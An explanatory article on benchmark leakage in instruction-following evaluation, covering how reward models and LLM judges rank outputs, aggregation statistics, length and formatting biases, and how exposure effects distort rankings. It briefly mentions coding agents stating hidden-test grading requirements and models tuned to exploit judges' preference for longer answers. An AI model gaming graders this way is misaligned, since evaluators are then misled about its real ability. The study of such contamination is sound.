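# Preventing benchmark leakage when reward models rank outputs on instruction-following benchmarks

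## The parts of the experiment and the ways a benchmark can leak

Benchmark leakage happens when material from a test gets into the training data of a model used in the test. In alignment research, the test is often an instruction-following benchmark, a fixed set of user requests that researchers use to compare or check language models' free-text answers. A model that has trained on those requests, or on good answers to them, can score well for that reason alone.

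The model that scores the answers can have the same fault. Researchers often want a reference ranking, an ordering of answers or models used as the standard for comparison, and a reward model can produce one by scoring each answer. If the reward model was trained on the benchmark's prompts and on records of which answers won, its ranking partly reflects that exposure. Researchers call data and models with this fault contaminated.

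### From base model to benchmark score

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *LSC-DPO*. They started with two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which had only learned to continue text. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate the answers in UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. They then trained the models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method at this stage, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Qu and colleagues compared DPO with ten other methods, including a new one of their own, and tested every resulting model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 6.8% after supervised fine-tuning,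 19.2% after DPO and 22.7% after the new method.

The policy is the model under training. DPO trains it directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but reinforcement learning on open-ended requests usually needs one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled preference examples, and then trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy by reinforcement learning on a different set of 7,500 examples. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model's outputs were converted into scores, and the update made high-scoring answers more likely. Checking only the policy's data for leakage would therefore have missed any benchmark material in the reward models' data.

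A reward model can also label preference data before the policy trains. In Li and Xu's *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the answers for about 60,000 preference pairs, and the reward model ArmoRM labeled the better answer in each pair. A reward model can also rank the finished answers at the very end, which is the use that produces a reference ranking.

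A judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to grade an answer or to choose between two. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), a pairwise judge usually sees both answers together, while a reward model scores each one separately and the higher score wins, though some of the reward models in Wang and colleagues' work also compare answers. The choice of judge can change which method scores higher. Li and Xu scored their new method and SimPO, an established one, on the same AlpacaEval prompts with two judges. With GPT-4 as judge, SimPO led by 51.9% to 49.0%. With Llama-3.3 70B, the new method led by 63.2% to 60.8%. Both gaps are close to the error of about 2.5 points that Li and Xu observed, so the results are best read as a tie, but a researcher who used only one judge could have reported a winner.

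The last role is the baseline model, which supplies the fixed answers that the policy's answers are compared with. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the policy's answer beats the baseline's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines and found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When they used OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, as the baseline, it beat every other model on roughly 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked.

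### Four benchmarks and two kinds of scoring

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions taken from five older public datasets. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024), the policy and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Judges favor long answers, so the length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. The result estimates what the policy's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

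MT-Bench is much smaller, with 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). Each question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite the first answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Usually, a judge scores each answer out of ten without comparing it to a baseline.

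In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. They grouped the prompts by topic, had a language model rate their quality, and drew two from each of 250 high-quality clusters. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the policy's answer with GPT-4-0314's on a five-point scale. It does this once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative-writing prompts.

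IFEval checks answers with short programs, so it needs no judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 541 prompts, each containing one or more instructions that a program can verify. There are 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, avoiding commas, or answering in JSON. The strict score is based on the answer as written. The loose score also counts an answer that passes after the program strips markdown emphasis or removes the first or last line, because a polite opening sentence can otherwise make a correct answer fail.

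The first three benchmarks score by preference and the fourth, IFEval, by program, which affects both what a score means and what can leak. A preference score has no ground truth. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2025) had judges rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria as well as overall, and found that the style rating tracked the overall verdict almost perfectly. Changing one salient fact in each of a strong model's answers lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. IFEval avoids this problem because its programs check specific instructions, such as writing an essay without commas, but it doesn't measure whether the essay is good.

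All four benchmarks remain in use. Li and Xu reported results on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and the original Arena-Hard in October 2026, and Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2.0 in August. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports prompt-level IFEval scores between 52% and 58% for a base model and eight training methods. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses both IFEval and IFBench, a newer related benchmark.

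The original Arena-Hard has the most serious problem. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 version that judged the earlier published results, so Qu and colleagues re-ran a set of public Llama-3-8B checkpoints with GPT-4.1 as judge. Every preference-trained checkpoint scored below the plain fine-tuned model it came from, the reverse of the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench results. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results. Li and Xu list the same retired GPT-4 version as both baseline and judge for AlpacaEval 2, so the retirement affects that benchmark too.

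### Six routes into the experiment

Benchmark material can enter at any stage where a model learns, and also at one stage where no model is learning.

| Route | What the stage uses | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Web pages, papers, code repositories | Prompts, published answers, preference labels, checking code |
| Fine-tuning examples | A prompt with an answer to imitate | Prompts and answers |
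| Preference pairs | A prompt, two answers and a label | Prompts, answers and labels |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | A prompt and a reward for the policy's own answer | Prompts, and the checking rule if a program gives the reward |
| The reward model's own data | Preference pairs | Prompts, answers and labels, which then shape the policy's rewards or the final ranking |
| Repeated selection of checkpoints | Benchmark scores of many versions | No text, but information about what the judge or checker rewards |

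The researcher has the least control over pre-training. A downloaded base model has already been trained on whatever its developer collected, and some recent public base models write out complete test questions with their answers when researchers let them keep generating past the question they were given. Much benchmark material is public. Zhou and colleagues published IFEval's prompts together with the checking code, and Zheng and colleagues released the MT-Bench questions with 3,000 expert votes on answers to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have since released about 900,000 judgments, most of them on Arena-Hard 2.0. Such votes and judgments are well suited to training a reward model, so a team that gathers public preference data without checking it closely could train one on labels from the same benchmark whose outputs it will later rank.

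Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need answers in the training data. If a benchmark prompt is in the pool, the policy can try many answers and learn from the ones that earn reward, so a search of the data for leaked answers would find nothing. If the reward comes from a checker like IFEval's, the policy is trained on the exact rule that will grade it. Grading rules can also leak when a benchmark keeps its tests hidden. Researchers have seen coding agents state grading requirements that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests.

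The reward model's training data are easy to overlook because they affect the policy only indirectly. Li and Xu's policy never trained on ArmoRM's data, but ArmoRM chose the better answer in each of the policy's training pairs. If ArmoRM had learned any benchmark labels, they could have biased those choices. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require checking ArmoRM's training data, which most papers don't do.

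Selecting a model by its benchmark score involves no contaminated text, so it isn't leakage in the strict sense, but it biases the score in the same direction. If a researcher trains twenty versions of a model and reports the one with the highest AlpacaEval score, some of that version's lead will be luck. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval began as a development metric, a tool for this kind of choice. Selection alone could produce the 2.4-point lead over SimPO that Li and Xu report with a Llama judge. Their headline setting is also the best of a sweep over their method's mixing weight, scored on the same AlpacaEval prompts by the same judge, while SimPO ran at its published parameters. Qu and colleagues were more careful. They narrowed their settings on a separate development subset of Anthropic-HH, another preference dataset, before the main AlpacaEval 2 evaluation, and then ran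 the same checkpoints on MT-Bench with no further tuning.

### Training on the test and training towards it

A developer can also optimise a model towards a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by synthesising similar examples, tuning to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) calls this benchmaxxing and distinguishes it from benchleaking, in which the benchmark's own test examples (its questions, reference answers or hidden tests) enter training. A model that reproduces test items absent from its input has probably been trained on them, whereas the sign of benchmaxxing is a high score that does not carry over to altered or newly written versions of the test. The paper's terms apply to instruction following, but its measurements do not, because its 20 base-model benchmarks do not include AlpacaEval, MT-Bench,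 Arena-Hard or IFEval.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) openly optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy for IFEval. They took instructions from a public fine-tuning set, added constraints of IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types, and used the programs that check those constraints as the reward. They did not train on IFEval's own prompts. The policy's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score also rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which they built from 58 types of constraint absent from the training set, so a good part of what it learned was general. But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

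Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, citing leading models' much lower scores on IFBench. They also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard, which weakens that evidence. A more persuasive result comes from a narrower experiment, in which they trained a policy on one range of values, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20. The policy did consistently worse on IFEval than when the two ranges matched, so some of the gain from training depended on the particular numbers in the test.

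Preference benchmarks can also leak through the judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained on human preferences. This is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer outputs, but it doesn't prove that they did so intentionally.

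The two faults need different remedies. Researchers can search the training data for leaked items and remove them. After benchmaxxing there may be no such item to find, and the only real check is a new set of prompts. A training item that poses a benchmark task in different words could count as either fault. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts only complete, nearly verbatim matches, which keeps false alarms rare but misses every paraphrase. *LIFT* (2026) describes IFBench's held-out constraint types as a counter to overfitting on IFEval. These types help against benchmaxxing only as long as developers also leave them out of training.

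## Ranking outputs with a reward model

To produce a reference ranking, a researcher gives a reward model every prompt with each model's answer and combines the resulting scores. The ranking depends on how the researcher combines them. Even a ranking that matches human opinion about whole models can be nearly useless for judging individual answers.

### What a reward score means

Most reward models learn under the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

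P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training fits the scores to a set of preference pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, give the usual objective, which is equivalent to minimising this loss over all pairs, with y_w as the better answer, y_l as the worse one and θ as the reward model's weights:

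Loss = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the better answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if one point below it. Training therefore changes the scores most where they contradict the labels.

Each term in the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change the loss. The training data therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. An answer that scores 3.0 on a request for a poem is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on a tax question, because the gap may come entirely from the prompts. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for scores of whole models, which comparisons fix only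 up to a common shift, and removes the ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero. A researcher can do the same for answers by subtracting each prompt's average score.

Score differences between outputs for the same prompt carry more information, but they depend on the reward model's scale. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found that one reward model's scores ran from about −0.1 to 0.4 and another's from about −3,000 to 5,000. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1,000 points would mean certainty, so gaps on the wider scale can't be read as probabilities. Averaging the two models' raw scores would also effectively ignore the first model.

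### From scores to a ranking of models

The researcher first fixes the prompts and the settings under which every model answers them: the system prompt, the maximum length, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A difference in settings can look like a difference in ability. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) reports human votes on twelve models. Eleven ran at temperature 0.2, while the oldest, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran at 0.7 and came last. It was probably the weakest anyway, but the higher temperature may also have contributed.

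Each model then answers every prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw. The researcher passes each prompt and answer to the reward model in the chat format it was trained on, then sorts the scores to rank them for each prompt. Saving the full table of scores lets the researcher redo the ranking later without any prompts that turn out to have leaked.

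There are several ways to combine the per-prompt results into one ranking of models:

- **Mean reward** averages a model's scores over all prompts, so large gaps count for more than small ones.
- **Median reward** takes the middle score instead, which limits the effect of extreme values.
- **Average win rate** takes the share of the other models that a model beats on each prompt, and averages it over the prompts. Only the order of the scores matters.
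- **Bradley–Terry strengths** apply the same formula as before to whole models. Each model i gets a strength s_i, and the fit chooses the strengths that best explain who beat whom, with P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j).

Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score. Gera and colleagues note that without ties, Bradley–Terry strengths and win rates produce similar rankings. Bradley–Terry is most useful when some pairs of models have been compared more often than others, as on Chatbot Arena.

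Two statistics measure how closely the result matches another ranking, such as one from human votes. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each model's positions in the two rankings of n models:

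ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho penalises one large change in rank more heavily than several small ones. Rho and Kendall's tau usually differ in size on the same data, so a rho from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable.

The last step is to estimate how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts. In a bootstrap, the researcher randomly draws prompts from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, and then recomputes the ranking. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each model keeps its place. All the models' scores on a prompt must stay together, because a hard or unusual prompt affects all of them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used 20,000 draws of this kind in a study of Arena-Hard's judge. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it does not detect a reward model that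 favors the same model on every prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores the answers of three models, A, B and C, to five prompts.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
| Prompt 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | C, A, B |
| Prompt 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Prompt 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B, C, A |
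| **Mean reward** | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.76 | A, B, C |
| **Average win rate** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B, A, C |

A beats both rivals on prompts 1 and 4, one rival on prompt 3, and neither on prompts 2 and 5, so its average win rate is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B. A ranks first by mean reward, but B ranks first by win rate on the same scores.

The two rankings agree on A against C and on B against C, but disagree on A against B, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. A and B each move by one place, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Neither value means much with three models, because a random ordering would reach a tau of 1/3 or more half the time.

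The mean and the win rate disagree because of the size of A's wins, especially its two-point lead over B on prompt 4. The mean counts that lead in full, while the win rate treats it like any other win. A compromise is to convert each gap into a Bradley–Terry probability before averaging. This gives A 0.57, B 0.51 and C 0.42, the same order as the mean, but limits how much one prompt can contribute. It makes sense only if the reward model's gaps correspond to probabilities.

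B's first place on win rate also depends on C. A beats B on three of the five prompts, B beats C on four, and C beats A on three. Removing C, the weakest model, would give A a win rate of 0.6 and B 0.4, reversing their order. Because adding a weak model to a win-rate comparison can change the winner, a researcher should decide which models to include before seeing the scores.

Mean reward does not have this problem, but it needs a complete table. Suppose the reward model had scored every answer to prompt 4 ten points lower, which would not affect the training loss. The means would become −0.66, −0.96 and −1.24, in the same order as before. But if C had failed to answer prompt 4 and the researcher had averaged its remaining four scores, C's mean would be 0.83 and it would move from last place to first. With medians, the shift can change the ranking even when the table is complete. A and B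 tie at 1.0 in the original scores, but after the shift B leads by 0.9 to 0.5. Subtracting each prompt's average before taking medians removes the problem.

Five prompts are too few to separate A from B, so the result is a tie. A's average lead is 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.55. About a third of bootstrap samples leave out prompt 4, and B has the higher mean on the other four prompts.

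### How well the rankings match human ones

With hundreds of prompts, the choice of aggregation method usually matters less. In JuStRank, the largest test of this kind, Gera and colleagues used 48 judges to score the answers of 63 models to the 500 prompts of the original Arena-Hard. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten general language models, each prompted in four ways. They then compared each resulting ranking with a ranking of 59 of the models built from about 300,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts.

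The best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached a tau of 0.82. ArmoRM reached 0.80 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 0.79. The best judge of any kind, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83, so reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as general models many times their size. The aggregation method had no significant effect on tau among the language-model judges, but the reward model ArmoRM's tau fell from 0.80 with mean reward to 0.76 with win rate.

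A tau of 0.82 means that about 91% of model pairs were in the human order, but many of those pairs were easy because the set included both early chat models and some of the strongest models of 2024. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings get much worse when the models perform similarly. Alignment experiments usually compare such models, made by applying several training methods to one base model, so the JuStRank figures are probably too optimistic for them. The voters also saw different prompts and answers from those the reward models scored, because the public vote data did not include the text.

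Most judges shared some errors. Gera and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards a model as the average difference between the model's win rates according to the judge and according to people, after correcting for judges that exaggerate all differences. Most judges ranked Athene-70B too high, often first. They ranked GPT-4-0613 too low, at a median of 38th, although human votes ranked it 27th. Adding more prompts would not fix such errors, and comparing two judges might not reveal them.

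Frick and colleagues avoided the mismatch in the text by having reward models score the same answers that people saw. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 models. On the instruction-following prompts, the reward models' tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. Single language-model judges did better, at 0.72 to 0.88.

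PPE also shows that a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the human vote on only 56.6% of all pairs, the lowest of any reward model tested, yet its ranking of the 20 models had the highest tau, 0.84. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with the human vote on 62.1% of pairs but had a tau of 0.57.

A reward model with higher accuracy can produce a worse ranking if its errors favor one model's style, because those errors accumulate over many prompts, while independent errors average out. For example, a reward model that scores the better of two models higher on 55% of prompts, with independent errors, would give the better model a majority over 500 prompts almost 99% of the time.

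A reward model that ranks outputs well also does not necessarily provide a good training signal. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label preference data, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained models, while tau and rho had almost no relation to people's preferences.

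*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task of ordering answers to a single prompt. It contains 842 instructions, each with a checklist of constraints and about seven answers. All the answers to an instruction came from the same model, which keeps differences in writing style small. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, checked every answer against every constraint. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. People then reviewed these preferences and discarded the ambiguous ones.

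Every dedicated reward model did badly. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had an average tau-b of 0.133, and only 0.039 on instructions that tested whether a response followed a system prompt. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model comparing answers in pairs, reached 0.513. Large general models did not always do well, though, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.048.

| Study | What the scorer ranks | Human standard | Best reward model (tau) | Best judge (tau) |
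|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gera and colleagues | 59 models, on 500 prompts | Votes on other prompts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Frick and colleagues, instruction-following prompts | 20 models | Votes on the same answers | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Wen and colleagues | About seven answers to one prompt | Checks of each constraint | 0.13 | 0.51 |

These results are compatible. The first two studies average the reward model's scores over many prompts, and the models they compare differ in many ways, including knowledge and style. The third does no averaging, and its answers differ mainly in whether they meet constraints. Similarly, when Frick and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers to IFEval prompts in PPE, nine reward models chose the correct one between 54% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

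A reward model can help rank models by general quality, but it is a poor way to decide which of several answers followed an instruction. If a program can check the constraint, it is the better choice. Otherwise, a general judge with a checklist is the stronger option. Giving GLM-4.6 the constraints one at a time raised its tau-b on *IF-RewardBench* from 0.270 to 0.422.

### Length and formatting

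Reward models, like judges, often give higher scores to longer answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that scores answers by length alone. It matched the human vote on 59.8% of pairs, more often than five of the trained reward models did, but it ranked the 20 models poorly, with a tau of 0.29.

The bias toward longer answers is clearest in pairs where the voter chose the shorter one. Starling-RM-34B agreed with people on 62.9% of all pairs but on only 39.2% of these. Agreement fell from 66.6% to 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B and rose from 59.3% to 62.7% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. This test is deliberately hard, because any scorer that gives weight to length will lose accuracy on it, even if longer answers are usually better. But accuracy well below 50% means length outweighed whatever made the shorter answer preferable.

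Formatting has similar effects. Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without particular features. ArmoRM scored the answer with bold text higher 98% of the time, but the answer with a list higher only 50.5% of the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, favored bold text 95.5% of the time and emojis only 15% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, favored every feature they tested. Two scorers can therefore rank a pair of models differently just because one model uses more emojis.

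Very little training data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the remaining 71,600 pairs. It favored bold answers 57.5% of the time. When they added roughly 500 pairs in which the bold answer always won, or 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 88%.

Removing all effect of length would go too far, because people also tend to like longer answers. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. The gap was much larger in AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judgments, at 298 words against 200. A researcher can fit a regression to the reward differences within each prompt, with terms for the model and for differences in length and formatting, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for a judge. A researcher can also strip the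 formatting from every answer and score them again. The regression adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias, so the adjusted and unadjusted rankings both belong in the results. If two models change order between the rankings, their comparison depends on style.

### Reward models compared with judges

A reward model takes less compute to run than an LLM judge. To rank 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, it has to score 16,500 answers. A judge that compares every pair of models needs 173,250 comparisons, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated, and twice as many if it judges each pair in both orders. It may also write out its reasoning for each comparison. Comparing every model with one baseline reduces the judge's total to about 16,500, but the ranking then depends on the baseline.

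That dependence can be large. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the ranking produced with each baseline to the ranking from all pairs. Tau ranged from 0.82 with o3 as the baseline to 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the group. Agreement with human rankings was much lower and also varied, from 0.32 to 0.58.

Comparing two models through a baseline also wastes the prompts on which both get the same result against it. On average, a pair of models got different results on only 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline, and on 61% with the best baseline. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a researcher needs 617 such prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that this requires 1,012 prompts in total with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.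 A reward model compares any two models directly and almost never produces a tie, so 617 prompts would be enough, though the original Arena-Hard has only 500.

A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. In JuStRank, Llama-3.1-405B reached a tau of 0.81 when it gave each answer a score out of 100, and 0.75 when it compared each answer with a baseline. Yorke fixed two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard 2.0 prompts and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also meant dropping some other instructions, lowered the tested model's score by 4.1 points out of 100. It changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties.

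A second run changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, even with identical instructions and the temperature at zero. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. But several models on the Arena-Hard leaderboard are within two points of each other, and three identical runs placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

A standard reward model has no judging instructions to vary, and a fixed copy on the researcher's own hardware gives the same output almost the same score every time. This makes its rankings easier to reproduce than those of a commercial model that its provider may change or retire. It doesn't make them more accurate, since a reward model that strongly favors bold text will do so on every run. An LLM judge is easier to redirect, because a researcher can instruct it to put accuracy first or give it a list of constraints, while changing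 what a reward model scores highly usually means retraining it.

### When the ranking can serve as a reference

Calling a ranking a reference means presuming that any ranking that disagrees with it is wrong. This presumption needs evidence from outside the reward model, and agreement with a second automatic scorer is weak evidence.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with five language-model judges, which re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. Humans had already voted on every comparison. The tau between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The more capable judges did not agree most closely with the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both reached 0.89.

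Han and Kim then looked at the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 right and missed the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest tau, gave a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with it removed most of these errors, but left only eight of the 23 pairs with a verdict. Without the human votes, a researcher could not have known whether a second judge was catching errors. Reward models may behave differently, but researchers face the same problem with them, especially when they share a base model or training data.

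Combining several scorers does not remove the need for human votes. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges reached a tau of 0.78, below the best single judges. Xu and colleagues show that treating unequal judges as equally reliable can bias the ranking. As comparisons accumulate, the confidence intervals shrink around the wrong values. Their alternative adds a factor γ_k to the Bradley–Terry formula for each judge k:

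P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

A judge whose verdicts barely track the differences between models gets a γ_k near zero and has little influence. The method estimates these factors from the comparisons alone, which improved agreement with human preferences on several datasets. But γ_k measures how sharply a judge follows the judges' joint ranking, so the method can't correct a bias that they all share.

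The most useful check is a sample of human votes on the experiment's own answers. The sample can be small if the models differ clearly. In Han and Kim's data, 100 votes or fewer reliably identified the winner for every pair in which people favored one model at least 60% of the time. For closer pairs, the number of votes needed rises quickly, and reporting a tie may be more sensible. Votes from another domain are a poor substitute. On marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at a rho of 0.35 or less.

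A reward model's ranking can be called a reference if it agrees with such votes on models as close together as those in the experiment, and if its order remains stable in the bootstrap and after adjustment for length and formatting. This claim should cover only the kind of prompt tested and the order of the models, not of individual answers. If the evidence can't separate two models, the reference should list them as tied.

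The reward model also must not have been trained on the votes, or its agreement with them may only reflect that training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk for PPE, whose votes are public, and suggest collecting a fresh set from Chatbot Arena when needed.

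## What leakage does to scores and rankings

Researchers use benchmark scores to estimate how well a model would handle requests it has not seen. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions matter only as a sample of what users might ask. If a policy has trained on them, its score also includes an exposure effect, which is how much better it does on them than it would on new instructions of the same kind. This effect would distort comparisons little if it were equal for all models, but models differ in what they have trained on and how much they retain.

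### How an exposure effect reverses a ranking

The reported win rate W of a model i has three parts:

W_i = w_i + e_i + sampling error

Here w_i is the model's win rate on unseen requests of the same kind, and e_i is its exposure effect. The gap between models A and B is then:

W_A − W_B = (w_A − w_B) + (e_A − e_B) + sampling error

Suppose model A would win 45% of comparisons on unseen requests and model B would win 48%. If A has trained on the benchmark and gained 6 points from it, while B has not, A will score 51% and B 48%, aside from sampling error. A then appears to be 3 points ahead of B when it is actually 3 points behind. On AlpacaEval, 6 points amount to about 48 extra wins.

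Many comparisons between training methods are decided by gaps this small. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the new method led DPO by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Nothing suggests that leakage caused that lead, but if leakage raised one method's score by 4 points more than the other's, it could create or hide a lead like it. If all the prompts had leaked, neither a larger benchmark nor a bootstrap would reveal the problem.

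Often only some prompts leak. The exposure effect is then the leaked share multiplied by the average gain on a leaked prompt, so a gain of 20 points on 30% of prompts also produces 6 points overall. A would still score about 45% on the other 70%, provided those prompts are equally hard. A researcher who knew which prompts had leaked could recover the right order by scoring the models only on the rest.

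The same leaked data can raise one model's score more than another's. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, added the same translation test items to the pre-training data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the items included both the source text and its translation, the larger model's score rose 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's on average. Two training methods applied to the same leaked preference pairs could also raise scores by different amounts if one fits its training data more closely.

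An exposed model can even reverse the order of two clean models in a ranking by average win rate if most of its extra wins are against one of them.

Leakage into the reward model distorts the reference ranking, which then partly repeats the benchmark's earlier judgments, including their mistakes. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Removing leaked pairs does not always lower a score, and Skywork's reward models scored higher after their developers did so.

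### Measuring the effect directly

Finding a benchmark item in the training data shows that exposure happened, but not how much it changed the score. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the exposure, as *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does in an experiment.

Each task gives the model a small data-processing problem, a unique key and four candidate values. In one problem, for example, the model must return all records whose value is at least some threshold, and the candidate thresholds are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private registry links the key to one of the four values. The problem does not reveal which one, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess. A fixed program inserts the model's chosen value into an SQL query or a Python function, and the answer counts as correct only if the resulting code gives the right output on all the hidden test data.

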